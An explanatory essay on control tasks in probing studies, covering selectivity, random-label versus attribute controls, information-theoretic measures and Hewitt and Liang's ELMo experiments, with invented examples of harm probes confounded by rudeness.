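# Independent control tasks in probing studies, and the problem of overlapping definitions of harm

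## What probes measure and why a control must be independent of the target

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry some property of the input. In perhaps the earliest studies, which Belinkov dates to 2015 in his review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers looked for grammatical properties in word vectors. Safety researchers now use probes on language models to look for the harmfulness of a user's request, which is much less clearly defined than grammar.

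A probe can score well even when the activations don't carry the target property. Researchers therefore add a control task, a second labelling of the same kind of input, to estimate the score a probe can reach without that property. The control works only if its labels are independent of the target labels. This independence is hard to achieve for harm, because harmful requests tend to share a vocabulary and a tone, and models tend to refuse them.

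### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. This list is the activation vector, h. To probe for harm, an experimenter collects prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless (the target label), runs them through the model, and saves h at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the prompt. The experimenter trains only the probe and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

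A linear probe gives each number in h a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until harmful prompts get high scores and harmless prompts low ones. We can think of w as a direction in the space of possible activations, and s as a measure of how far a prompt lies along it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, describes a cruder method, which subtracts the average activation of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones and uses the difference as the direction. With either method, the experimenter then scores prompts that were not used in training.

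To classify prompts by their scores, the experimenter chooses a threshold, such as zero, and counts any prompt that scores above it as harmful. Accuracy is the share of these classifications that match the labels, and it depends on both the threshold and the mix of prompts. If 95% of the prompts are harmless, a probe that classifies every prompt as harmless is 95% accurate.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a fixed threshold will work on new data. If a probe has an AUROC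 of 1.0 and a new batch of prompts raises every score by the same large amount, the AUROC stays at 1.0 but the old threshold flags every prompt.

Neither number shows that the model uses the property. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method. Showing use requires an experiment that changes the model's activations. The question here is only what the probe has picked up.

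### Two ways to a misleading score

The probe may have memorised its training prompts. If h has 4,000 numbers and there are 1,000 training prompts, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of those prompts, even one assigned by coin toss. Testing on held-out prompts protects against this only if they share nothing with the training prompts that the probe could have memorised.

In grammar experiments, the same words appear in both the training and test data, so a probe can score well by memorizing each word's label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore introduced a random-label control, in which they gave each word a random label and measured how well a probe could learn it. They called the target score minus the control score selectivity.

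How much such a control can reveal depends on what the training and test items share. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) includes two cases. In one, the training and test splits contain the same words, so a control probe can score well on test data by memorising word identities. In the other, the items are short word sequences and no sequence occurs in both splits, so memorising does not improve the probe's test score.

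Prompts in the test set usually don't appear in the training set. If each prompt has its own random binary label, a probe will therefore score about 50% on the test set, however well it memorises. Belinkov similarly notes that it is unclear how to apply the word-level control to properties of whole sentences. Random labels can still be used to check the experimental procedure. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this by shuffling the training labels and leaving the test labels unchanged, which tests whether the held-out score comes merely from the balance of labels or the fitting procedure. If an experimenter generates prompts from templates and the same templates appear in both the training and test sets, assigning a random label to each template would be closer to the original word-level control.

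Alternatively, the probe may have learned to detect a real, general property that merely accompanies the target. Testing on new prompts does not reveal this, because the property accompanies the target in those prompts too.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses a related problem, detecting whether a model has seen a given text in training. Liu and colleagues trained a probe to separate seen texts from unseen ones and reported an AUROC of 0.698 on a standard test set. But the seen texts in that set are older than the unseen ones and differ in topic and style, and Das and colleagues had shown that a classifier with no access to the model does well on such a split. On another test, where seen and unseen items came from the same dataset, Liu's probe scored only 0.540 and 0.519. Some of that drop may be because the models had seen the training items only once or twice. Even so, Braun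 is right that a probe that learns to separate two sets of items will use anything that separates them.

The remedy is an attribute control, whose label is a real property other than the target, such as topic, length or rudeness. A simpler check is a classifier that uses only the text, not the model's activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* includes one based on counts of three- to five-character strings. If such a classifier does nearly as well as the probe, surface wording is enough to explain the score, though this doesn't prove that the probe relies on wording.

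One control should not be substituted for the other. Barez and colleagues overstate what the random-label control shows when they write that high selectivity against random labels indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property. A probe that detects rudeness instead of harm would also have high selectivity, because it generalizes to new prompts and a probe trained on random labels does not. Braun requires both controls, which seems clearly right for harm.

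### A thousand prompts

An invented data set makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 prompts, with a harm label and a rudeness label for each:

| | Rude | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 400 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 100 | 400 |

Half the prompts are harmful and half are rude, so each label is balanced. The agreement rate, the share of prompts on which the two labels coincide, is 80%. If the labels were independent, it would be 50%, and knowing that a prompt is rude would not help predict whether it is harmful. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) calls this quantity predictive correlation.

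Suppose the activations encode rudeness but not harm. A probe trained on the harm labels learns to detect rudeness, the only encoded feature that correlates with them, and reaches 80% accuracy on harm. Its AUROC is also 0.80, so switching metrics doesn't reveal the problem. A random-label control scores 50%, which gives the probe a selectivity of 30 points and leads the experimenter to conclude, falsely, that the activations encode harm.

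In the reverse case, the activations encode only harm, and the harm probe scores 100%. A second probe is trained on rudeness as an attribute control. The activations contain nothing about rudeness, but the probe can predict it from harm and scores 80%. Selectivity is therefore 20 points, the highest possible when the control scores 80%. With independent labels, the same model and the same kind of probe would have shown 50 points, so the choice of prompts makes a true finding look marginal.

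Kumar and colleagues found this floor in real data. They tried to remove information about negation words, such as "never" and "nothing", from the activations of a classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicts another. Negation words often go with contradiction. After the removal, the accuracy of a probe for negation levelled off above 50%, at a value that followed the agreement rate. As they point out, this would have happened even if the removal had worked perfectly, because the features for contradiction still predict negation that often. A failed removal could also produce the same accuracy.

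Scoring the probes only on discordant items, where the two labels differ, makes them easier to tell apart. The invented set contains 200 such items, 100 harmful but polite and 100 rude but harmless. On these, a probe that detects harm scores 100%, while a probe that detects rudeness scores 0%, which is worse than chance because the rudeness label always gives the wrong answer about harm. The gap between the two probes is therefore 100 points on the discordant items, compared with 20 points on the full set.

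Discordant items also put headline numbers in their place. The overall accuracy in this data set is

0.8 × (accuracy where the labels agree) + 0.2 × (accuracy where they differ)

so a probe that is perfect on the first group and no better than a coin on the second reports 90%. Many readers would take 90% as strong evidence that the probe had found harm. On the only prompts that can settle the matter, it has found nothing.

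If the experimenter holds out a fifth of the prompts for testing, the test set contains only about 40 discordant ones, and the margin of error around 50% is roughly 15 points either way. It is better to collect a balanced set from the start, with 250 prompts for each of the four combinations of harm and rudeness. A probe that detects only rudeness then scores 50% on harm, so overall accuracy doesn't make it look like it detects harm.

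### Why subtraction is the wrong sum for an attribute

Subtracting a rudeness probe's score on rudeness from a harm probe's score on harm gives a poor measure of selectivity if the model represents rudeness, as a capable language model very likely does. This is true even when the data are balanced so that the two labels are independent.

Subtracting the control probe's score makes sense when the control labels are random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) states the assumption behind this, which is that activations cannot encode a random task, so the control score is due entirely to the probe. An attribute control, such as rudeness, is a real property that the activations may encode, even perfectly. In that case the harm and rudeness probes can both score 100%, and selectivity is zero even though the model represents harm clearly. The subtraction then compares how easily a probe can extract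 each of the two properties, which is not the question the study set out to answer.

Cross-prediction tests more directly what a probe detects. It compares the predictions of a probe trained on harm, without retraining, with the rudeness labels of a balanced set of prompts. A probe that detects only harm scores 50% on rudeness, while one that detects only rudeness scores 100%. A probe that labels a prompt harmful only when the prompt is both harmful and rude scores 75% on either label.

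The table shows this for the invented case. In the two selectivity columns, probes are trained and tested on the same kind of data. The last column shows how the harm probe trained on the original 1,000 prompts scores on balanced ones.

| What the activations carry | Selectivity, overlapping labels | Selectivity, balanced labels | Harm probe scored against rudeness, balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
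| Harm only | +20 points | +50 points | 50% |
| Rudeness only | −20 points | −50 points | 100% |
| Both, separately | 0 | 0 | 50%, if the probe reads harm alone |

The bottom row matters in practice, and subtraction gives zero there under either design. Cross-prediction gives the same result for the top and bottom rows, as it should, since the harm probe does the same thing in both. Cross-prediction needs the balanced prompts, because on the original 1,000 a flawless harm probe would score 80% against rudeness, which is the rate at which the harm and rudeness labels agree. The result has to be read alongside the probe's score on harm, because a probe that has learned nothing will also tend to score about 50% on rudeness.

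The condition in that last cell, "if the probe reads harm alone", can fail even when harm by itself gives perfect accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that a linear probe can also use rudeness if training pushes it towards the widest possible gap between the two classes. This happens when rudeness matches the harm label among the prompts closest to the dividing line, the mildly harmful and the nearly harmful. Putting some weight on rudeness then widens the gap, even though it doesn't improve accuracy. The proof assumes that the activations keep the two properties in separate coordinates, which real models may not do, and the accompanying experiments used small language encoders. But the assumption makes it easier for a probe to isolate harm, so the result is if anything discouraging.

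Experimenters should therefore balance the training prompts as well as the test prompts. If there are too few discordant prompts for this, they can hold the attribute fixed, for instance by training the probe only on polite prompts so that rudeness cannot help it. Kumar and colleagues hold the attribute fixed to get a "clean" classifier for comparison. Neither method controls for properties the experimenter has not labelled. Researchers have also proposed other scores. For example, *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what the activations add once the probe already has the baseline information, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) relates the gain over a simple baseline to what the inputs make predictable.

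### Orthogonal labels and orthogonal directions

An independent control is often called an orthogonal one, which causes confusion because "orthogonal" also describes two directions in activation space that meet at a right angle. Independence is a property of the labels on a list of prompts, so anyone can check it in a spreadsheet before loading a model. It neither implies nor follows from a right angle between two directions.

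Suppose a model stores harm and rudeness along two axes at exactly 90 degrees, while the labels of the 1,000 prompts still agree 80% of the time. This overlap distorts the measured angle between the two directions. If each property is +1 or −1 on its own axis, the harm direction is the average for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Because harmful prompts are mostly rude, that difference includes a rudeness component and equals (2, 1.2). The same method gives (1.2, 2) for rudeness, so the measured directions are 28 degrees apart instead of 90. On balanced prompts, the calculation returns 90 degrees.

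Independent labels do not guarantee orthogonal directions. The harm and rudeness labels are independent in the balanced prompts, but if a model stores rudeness at 45 degrees to harm, the measured directions will still be 45 degrees apart.

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove a related statement about projections, meaning how far each activation lies along a direction. In three or more dimensions, a right angle between two directions is neither necessary nor sufficient for the projections to be statistically independent. Their counterexample to sufficiency uses points spread evenly over the surface of a unit sphere. The coordinate axes are perpendicular, but the squares of each point's coordinates must add up to one, so a point far out along one axis must have small coordinates on the others.

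In a third sense, two directions are independent if intervening on one does not affect the other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) examines pairs of orthogonal directions linked to a model's refusal of requests. Intervening on either direction changed how strongly the activations aligned with the other, so the directions were orthogonal but not independent in this sense. A paper that reports orthogonal directions for harm and refusal may therefore be right about the angle and still leave open whether the directions act separately, and whether its harm labels were independent of refusal in the prompts it used.

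## Random labels for word types: the 2019 part-of-speech experiment

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word in a sentence a grammatical category, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. By 2018, probes could do this very accurately from the activations of language models, which suggested that the models had learned the categories. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, cast doubt on this by comparing probes on trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time, with probes on an LSTM whose weights were random. With all the labelled data, the probe on the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the probe on the best trained one. With 1% of the data, it did worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

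Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising. An untrained network has learned no grammar, but its activations still depend on its input words, so a probe given enough labelled sentences can recover those words and memorise the tags that go with them. To check this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. This left open how much a probe could memorise from a trained network.

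Hewitt and Liang designed their control task to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model that Peters, Neumann and colleagues introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018). Newer models have long since superseded it. ELMo first builds a vector for each word from its letters, ignoring the rest of the sentence. Two LSTM layers then process the sentence in both directions, so each word's activations also reflect its context. Peters and colleagues concluded that the lower layer carries more information about syntax and the upper layer carries more about a word's meaning in context.

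### One random tag for each word

The control depends on the difference between word types and word tokens. The phrase "the dog and the cat" has five tokens but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. For each type in the vocabulary, Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave it to every token of that type. If they drew the preposition tag for "walk", the word keeps that tag in both "they walk home" and "a long walk", although it is a verb in the first and a noun in the second. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the control labels have roughly the same balance as the target labels.

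No language model can have learned these random tags in advance. But each word type keeps its tag, so a probe can memorise the tags from the training sentences and apply them in new sentences, as long as it can identify each word from the activations.

The control task replaces the real labels with random ones but keeps the activations of the model under study, so it measures what a probe can memorise from that model. Testing a probe on an untrained network instead keeps the real labels and changes the activations. Selectivity here is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random tags, using separately trained probes of the same design, so it can change with either the probe design or the activations.

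Memorisation can mislead even when it accounts for only part of the score. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's blog post about the work, illustrates this with a toy language. In English, a model's activations might similarly separate nouns from other words but not distinguish verbs from adjectives. A probe that can also recover word identity can memorise which of the remaining words are verbs, and its accuracy would then suggest that the model distinguishes all three categories.

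A probe cannot memorise a random tag for a word that never appears in training. The highest possible control score is therefore the share of test tokens whose types occur in the training data, plus the share of the remaining tokens that the probe tags correctly by chance. Brants (2000), in *TnT*, trained a tagger on 90% of the Wall Street Journal text in the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English, and found that 2.9% of the tokens in the rest were new words. Hewitt and Liang used the same collection with a different split, so their ceiling was probably also near 97%. Their probes also scored about 97% on the real tags, so a probe able to memorise every word's random tag would have had a selectivity close to zero.

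Hewitt and Liang built a second control for syntax. In a dependency tree, each word except the root has a parent, the word it depends on. In "she ate the apple", for example, the parent of "apple" is "ate". The probe has to identify the parent's position in the sentence. For the control, they randomly gave each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. A fixed random position for each type would not work, because a ten-word sentence has no position 30.

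### How much the probes memorised

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on up to 39,832 sentences. For tagging, the linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each tag and chooses the tag with the highest score. The other probes are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, each of 1,000 units by default. For dependencies, the simplest probe is bilinear. It scores word j as a possible parent of word i by combining their activation vectors through a matrix of learned weights, A:

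s = hⱼᵀ A hᵢ + b

Each cell in the table shows accuracy on the real task, accuracy on the control, and selectivity, which is the first minus the second. A few selectivities are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Task and probe | Default settings | With dropout | Settings chosen using the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
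| Tagging, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Tagging, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| Dependencies, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

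On real tags, the default linear probe scores 97.2% and the network with one hidden layer scores 97.3%. On random tags, the linear probe scores 71.2%, while the network scores 92.8%, only about four points below the likely ceiling. The network's 0.1-point advantage on real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo stores grammatical information in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. But the linear probe also memorises a lot, so choosing a simple probe does not remove the problem.

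Shrinking the one-layer network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 (one passage of the paper gives 45) raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. A plausible explanation is that real tags follow general patterns that ten units can represent, while thousands of arbitrary pairings of words and tags are harder to compress. Weight decay, which penalises large weights in the probe, also improved selectivity at some settings.

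Training on fewer sentences also widened the gap between tagging accuracy and control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise individual words. But part of this gain is automatic, because a smaller training set leaves more test words unseen, which lowers the highest possible accuracy on the control task even if the probe memorises just as readily.

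Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs or hidden units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time. It did not reliably help the networks, and in tagging it slightly lowered the selectivity of both. But it helped the simpler probes, raising the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 and the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7.

Hewitt and Liang's text wrongly gives the bilinear probe's selectivity without dropout as 16.7, while their results table lists it as 6.6. The mistake affects their argument that their chosen settings were considerably more selective than dropout in every case. For the bilinear probe, the chosen setting has a selectivity of only 7.9, less than half the figure with dropout.

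The dependency scores also show why selectivity is hard to compare between tasks. The default network with one hidden layer has a selectivity of −0.7, so it learns the random attachment rules slightly better than real syntax. Three fixed rules are easier to learn than the structure of English sentences, so the negative score doesn't measure how much syntax ELMo contains. The networks also find real parents more accurately than the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might reasonably choose a network for this task.

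Hewitt and Liang also examined the errors of ten linear probes and ten one-layer networks trained to tag words. The networks often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank has a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the networks were combining separate signs of plurality and of being a name, a distinction that might not reflect how ELMo itself represents the word. But the networks were better than the linear probes at telling adjectives from nouns, as with "rental" in "rental equipment". This could be because the activations contain finer grammatical information, or because the networks memorised how particular words are usually tagged in the treebank.

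### Which ELMo layer is better?

Earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first LSTM layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the layers again, this time by selectivity. They also tested an untrained network, an LSTM with random weights that processes ELMo's trained, letter-based word vectors. In this table, the random-tag scores for layer 2 and the untrained network were calculated by subtraction from the paper's other figures.

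| Activations | Linear probe: real / random / selectivity | One hidden layer: real / random / selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 / 75.7 / 20.6 | 97.1 / 95.5 / 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 / 65.2 / 31.4 | 97.0 / 88.2 / 8.8 |

With the linear probe, layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but layer 2 scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity, entirely because its control-task score is 6 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this control-task difference explains layer 1's higher accuracy. Word identity strongly predicts part of speech and is probably easier to recover from layer 1, which is closer to the input. Probes on layer 1 may therefore score higher because they rely on word identity, even if the layer does not represent grammatical categories any better.

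In part-of-speech tagging, a probe with one hidden layer scores 97.0% on ELMo's layer 2 and 97.1% on the untrained network, so accuracy alone shows no benefit from ELMo's training. But the probe memorises random tags much less well from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on layer 2 must rely on properties that emerged in training.

"Must" is too strong, because the control shows how well a probe can memorise random tags, not how another probe predicted the real ones. In his blog post, Hewitt writes more carefully that the comparison between ELMo's two layers is consistent with the word-identity explanation but does not confirm it. The pattern also doesn't hold for every probe, although the paper claims it does. For dependencies, the bilinear probe is slightly less selective on layer 2 (6.2) than on layer 1 (6.7).

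Hewitt, Liang and two colleagues later tested the explanation more directly in *Conditional probing*, where they gave each probe ELMo's original word vector as baseline information. A layer was therefore not penalized for losing information already in that vector. When they simply subtracted the score of a probe on the word vector alone, layer 1 scored 0.20 bits on fine-grained part-of-speech tags and layer 2 scored 0.16. With the new method, the scores were 0.21 and 0.20.

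So word identity seems to explain most of layer 1's lead, as Hewitt and Liang suspected. But layer 2 is still slightly behind, so its higher selectivity did not prove that its representation was better. For labels describing the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, layer 1 stays clearly ahead even with the new method, with 1.00 bits compared with 0.87 for layer 2.

### What random tags leave untested

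Researchers still use the word-type control. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), Li and Subramani apply the method to 25 language models with up to 8 billion parameters, across six languages. Their probes for inflection, such as tense or number, have selectivities of roughly 40 to 60 points. As with ELMo, linear probes are generally more selective than small networks.

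Li and Subramani's other target shows how selectivity can fail. They trained probes to identify a word's lexeme, the base word behind its different forms, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, the linear probes reached 80% to 100% accuracy in early layers, but selectivity stayed close to zero. They take this as a sign that surface correlations explain most of the early accuracy. But a word's form usually determines its lexeme, just as it determines its random label, so a probe that recognises the form can learn both. We would therefore expect low selectivity here even if the model represents lexemes well.

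High selectivity can also mislead if the probe relies on a property that many words share. Brants reports that 98% of words ending in "able" in the Wall Street Journal text are adjectives. Because ELMo builds its word vectors from letters, its activations may well carry information about word endings. A probe that used only this ending could tag "fashionable" correctly without detecting its grammatical role in the sentence, and could do the same for "-able" words it had never seen. The control would not reveal this, because each "-able" word gets its own random tag, which the ending does not help predict. Revealing it requires an attribute control, in this case one whose labels depend on word endings.

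## What a selectivity score shows, and the objections to random labels

In 2020, researchers began to dispute what Hewitt and Liang's subtraction measures. The dispute was about studies of grammar, but its outcome also matters for studies of harm, where the items are whole prompts instead of words.

### Degrading the activations instead of the labels

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that random word-type labels make an unnatural task. In real English, a word's grammatical role depends on its sentence. "Blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". In the control task, every "blind" has the same tag, so the best possible solver only memorises each word's tag. A researcher who picks the probe with the highest selectivity may therefore pick one that is merely bad at memorising.

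Part of this objection is weak. The control is designed to reward memorisation because it measures memorisation. Removing ambiguity also changes little for part of speech, since, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out, most words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech. The objection is stronger against selectivity as a rule for choosing probes, because knowing a language involves memorising facts about particular words.

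Their alternative keeps the real labels and degrades the activations. It starts from mutual information, the amount by which the activations R reduce uncertainty about the label T:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, which is 1 bit for a balanced yes/no label, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy gives an upper limit on it. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. A better probe gives a tighter limit, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex. They see a false choice between saying that the activations encode the property and saying that the probe has learned the task.

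A control function, c, turns each activation vector into a poorer one. Theirs replaces the vector with a fixed vector for the word, which discards the context. The information gain is what the full activations add:

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

Processing cannot create information, so the true gain is never negative. Pimentel and colleagues estimated this gain for BERT, an early transformer language model, in eleven languages. For part of speech, BERT's estimate was higher than the control's in only five. The estimated gain is the difference between two probes' cross-entropies, so some of the other six results may reflect how well each probe fitted. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's estimate was higher in every language, but by at most 12%.

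The same idea applies to the thousand invented prompts, where harm and rudeness agree 80% of the time. Harm has an entropy of 1 bit, and a control function that keeps only rudeness leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it. If the activations encode only rudeness, the best harm probe also has a cross-entropy of 0.72 bits, so the gain is zero, although the same probe had a selectivity of 30 points against random labels. A control function can therefore serve as an attribute control if the experimenter picks the right attribute. If the function had kept only prompt length, and length were unrelated to harm, the same probe would have shown a gain of 0.28 bits.

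Pimentel and colleagues also prove that a model's activations cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does, because the model computes them from the sentence. Likewise, the text of a prompt contains everything about its harmfulness that the activations contain. A model can make this information easier to extract, but mutual information doesn't measure ease of extraction. The result is awkward for probing in general, and it undercuts the advice to use the most powerful probe, since a powerful enough probe could work from the raw text.

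### What a difference in loss contains

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between informative activations and a probe that has learned the task. They split the probe's loss into three terms:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the extra loss caused by the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that cross-entropy can be low either because I(T;R) is high, meaning the activations are informative, or because KL is low, meaning the probe has learned the task.

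The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow in the sense that matters most. KL cannot be negative, so if the activations carry no information about a balanced label, no probe can average less than 1 bit of loss on new data. KL does matter when comparing layers, because a probe may fit one layer better than another that carries the same information.

They then apply the split to the control task. Writing c(T) for the random labels and KL_c for the control probe's divergence, the difference is

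control loss − target loss = H(c(T)) − H(T) + I(T;R) − I(c(T);R) + KL_c − KL

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the random labels are independent of the activations, so I(c(T);R) is zero. The difference then equals I(T;R), apart from a constant and the gap between the two divergences. The estimated information gain has an error of nearly the same form, so they conclude that control tasks and control functions are equivalent when the randomisation is perfect.

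But the assumption fails for Hewitt and Liang's control. The tags are random when the experimenter draws them, but afterwards each word determines its tag, and the activations usually reveal the word. If they reveal it perfectly, I(c(T);R) is not zero but equal to H(c(T)), its highest possible value. The formula then reduces to

control loss − target loss = KL_c − KL − H(T|R)

The main term is now KL_c, which measures how badly the probe fits arbitrary labels. Selectivity therefore depends more on how easily this probe learns each labelling than on how much information the activations hold. Pimentel's word-level control function also violates the assumption of perfect randomisation, because it keeps the word, which predicts its part of speech.

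Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments don't support the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. They trained probes on a multilingual version of BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked the probes by each criterion. The rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because the correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion were just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18. But with correlations this low, a probe's place in one ranking barely helps to predict its place in the other.

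### Random labels on an untrained model

*Probing via Prompting* tests the assumption that the control score depends only on the probe. If it did, the score would stay about the same whatever activations the probe received.

The experiment compares two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. This method trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens and places it before the sentence, and the language model then predicts the label. The model is GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, either trained or with its weights reset at random. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on real part-of-speech tags, accuracy on one random tag per word, and selectivity.

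| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 / 74.5 / 19.8 | 13.1 / 7.7 / 5.5 |
| Network probe | 94.0 / 69.6 / 24.4 | 47.9 / 45.7 / 2.2 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 / 48.8 / 40.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 / 3.1 |

Prompting is the least selective method on the trained model. It learns almost nothing from the untrained model, so by that test it adds the least knowledge of its own. For comparison, always guessing the most common tag would score 12.6% on the real tags and 6.6% on the random ones. Prompting's rank differs between the two tests because the random-tag score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Its random-tag score is 74.48% on the trained model and 7.66% on the untrained one.

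That drop is somewhat inflated, because prompting works through the model's own layers, so resetting the weights also breaks the probe. The other two methods give cleaner evidence because their classifiers sit outside the model. Their random-tag scores still fall, by 24 and 13 points.

The original assumption is therefore wrong as stated, but the control is still useful. It measures how well a particular probe can memorise labels from particular activations, so it is reasonable to use it to compare two probes on the same layer. Comparing two layers or two models is riskier, because a layer can gain selectivity by making words harder to identify. Removing the network's training also doesn't always lower the control score. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network made random tags slightly easier to learn, probably because it still received trained word vectors.

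### Counting the bits in a message

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure more directly how easily information can be extracted. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), which uses their measure, explains it as a message between two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, the message can be short.

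In the online version of the code, Alice sends the labels in blocks:

1. She sends the first block without any prediction, which costs log₂ C bits per label when there are C possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. She uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction is cheap and a confident wrong one is expensive.
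4. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat until none are left.

If the first block ends at item t₁ and pᵢ is the probability from the probe after i blocks, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ C − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their activations)

The message length depends on how quickly the probe learns as well as on its final accuracy. Suppose a probe is trained on two models, with 1,000 prompts each and balanced harm labels, and eventually reaches 95% accuracy on both. It needs 50 prompts to get there on the first model and 500 on the second. If each label takes 1 bit before that point and 0.29 bits after it, the messages take about 320 and 640 bits, even though the final accuracy is the same.

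Voita and Titov applied this to the 2019 part-of-speech experiment. On ELMo's letter-based word vectors, a network probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the online code took 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. The probe could memorise the random tags, but it needed far more data to do so. On the first LSTM layer, accuracy on the real tags rose by only 3.8 points, to 97.5%, while their code length fell by almost half, to 96,000 bits. A second version of the code, which also counts the bits needed to send the probe, gave the same ordering.

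Description length thus reveals a difference that can't be seen in accuracy once a probe is near its ceiling. But it doesn't establish that the probe is detecting harm itself. If harmful prompts are mostly rude and rudeness is easy to detect, a probe for rudeness will also shorten the message.

### Why shuffled labels stop working on whole prompts

Most prompts, unlike words, occur only once, so a probe cannot reuse a memorised random label on the test set. The independence that Zhu and Rudzicz assumed holds for held-out prompts, but this makes the control uninformative, because its expected accuracy on a balanced set is 50% for any probe and any model, so selectivity is simply accuracy minus 50 points.

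Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an example from small models trained on artificial sequences. The three tasks are tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), counting open brackets, and following the arrangement of three objects through a series of swaps and rotations. For the control, Jiang gave each sequence the complete list of labels from another sequence and trained new probes, using ten shuffles across three training runs of the models.

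The average control score for every task and layer was within a quarter of a point of the score obtainable from position in the sequence alone. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

| Task | Probe accuracy | Control baseline | Selectivity | Share of control error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0% | 50.0% | 50.0 points | 1.00 |
| Open brackets | 100.0% | 24.2% | 75.8 points | 1.00 |
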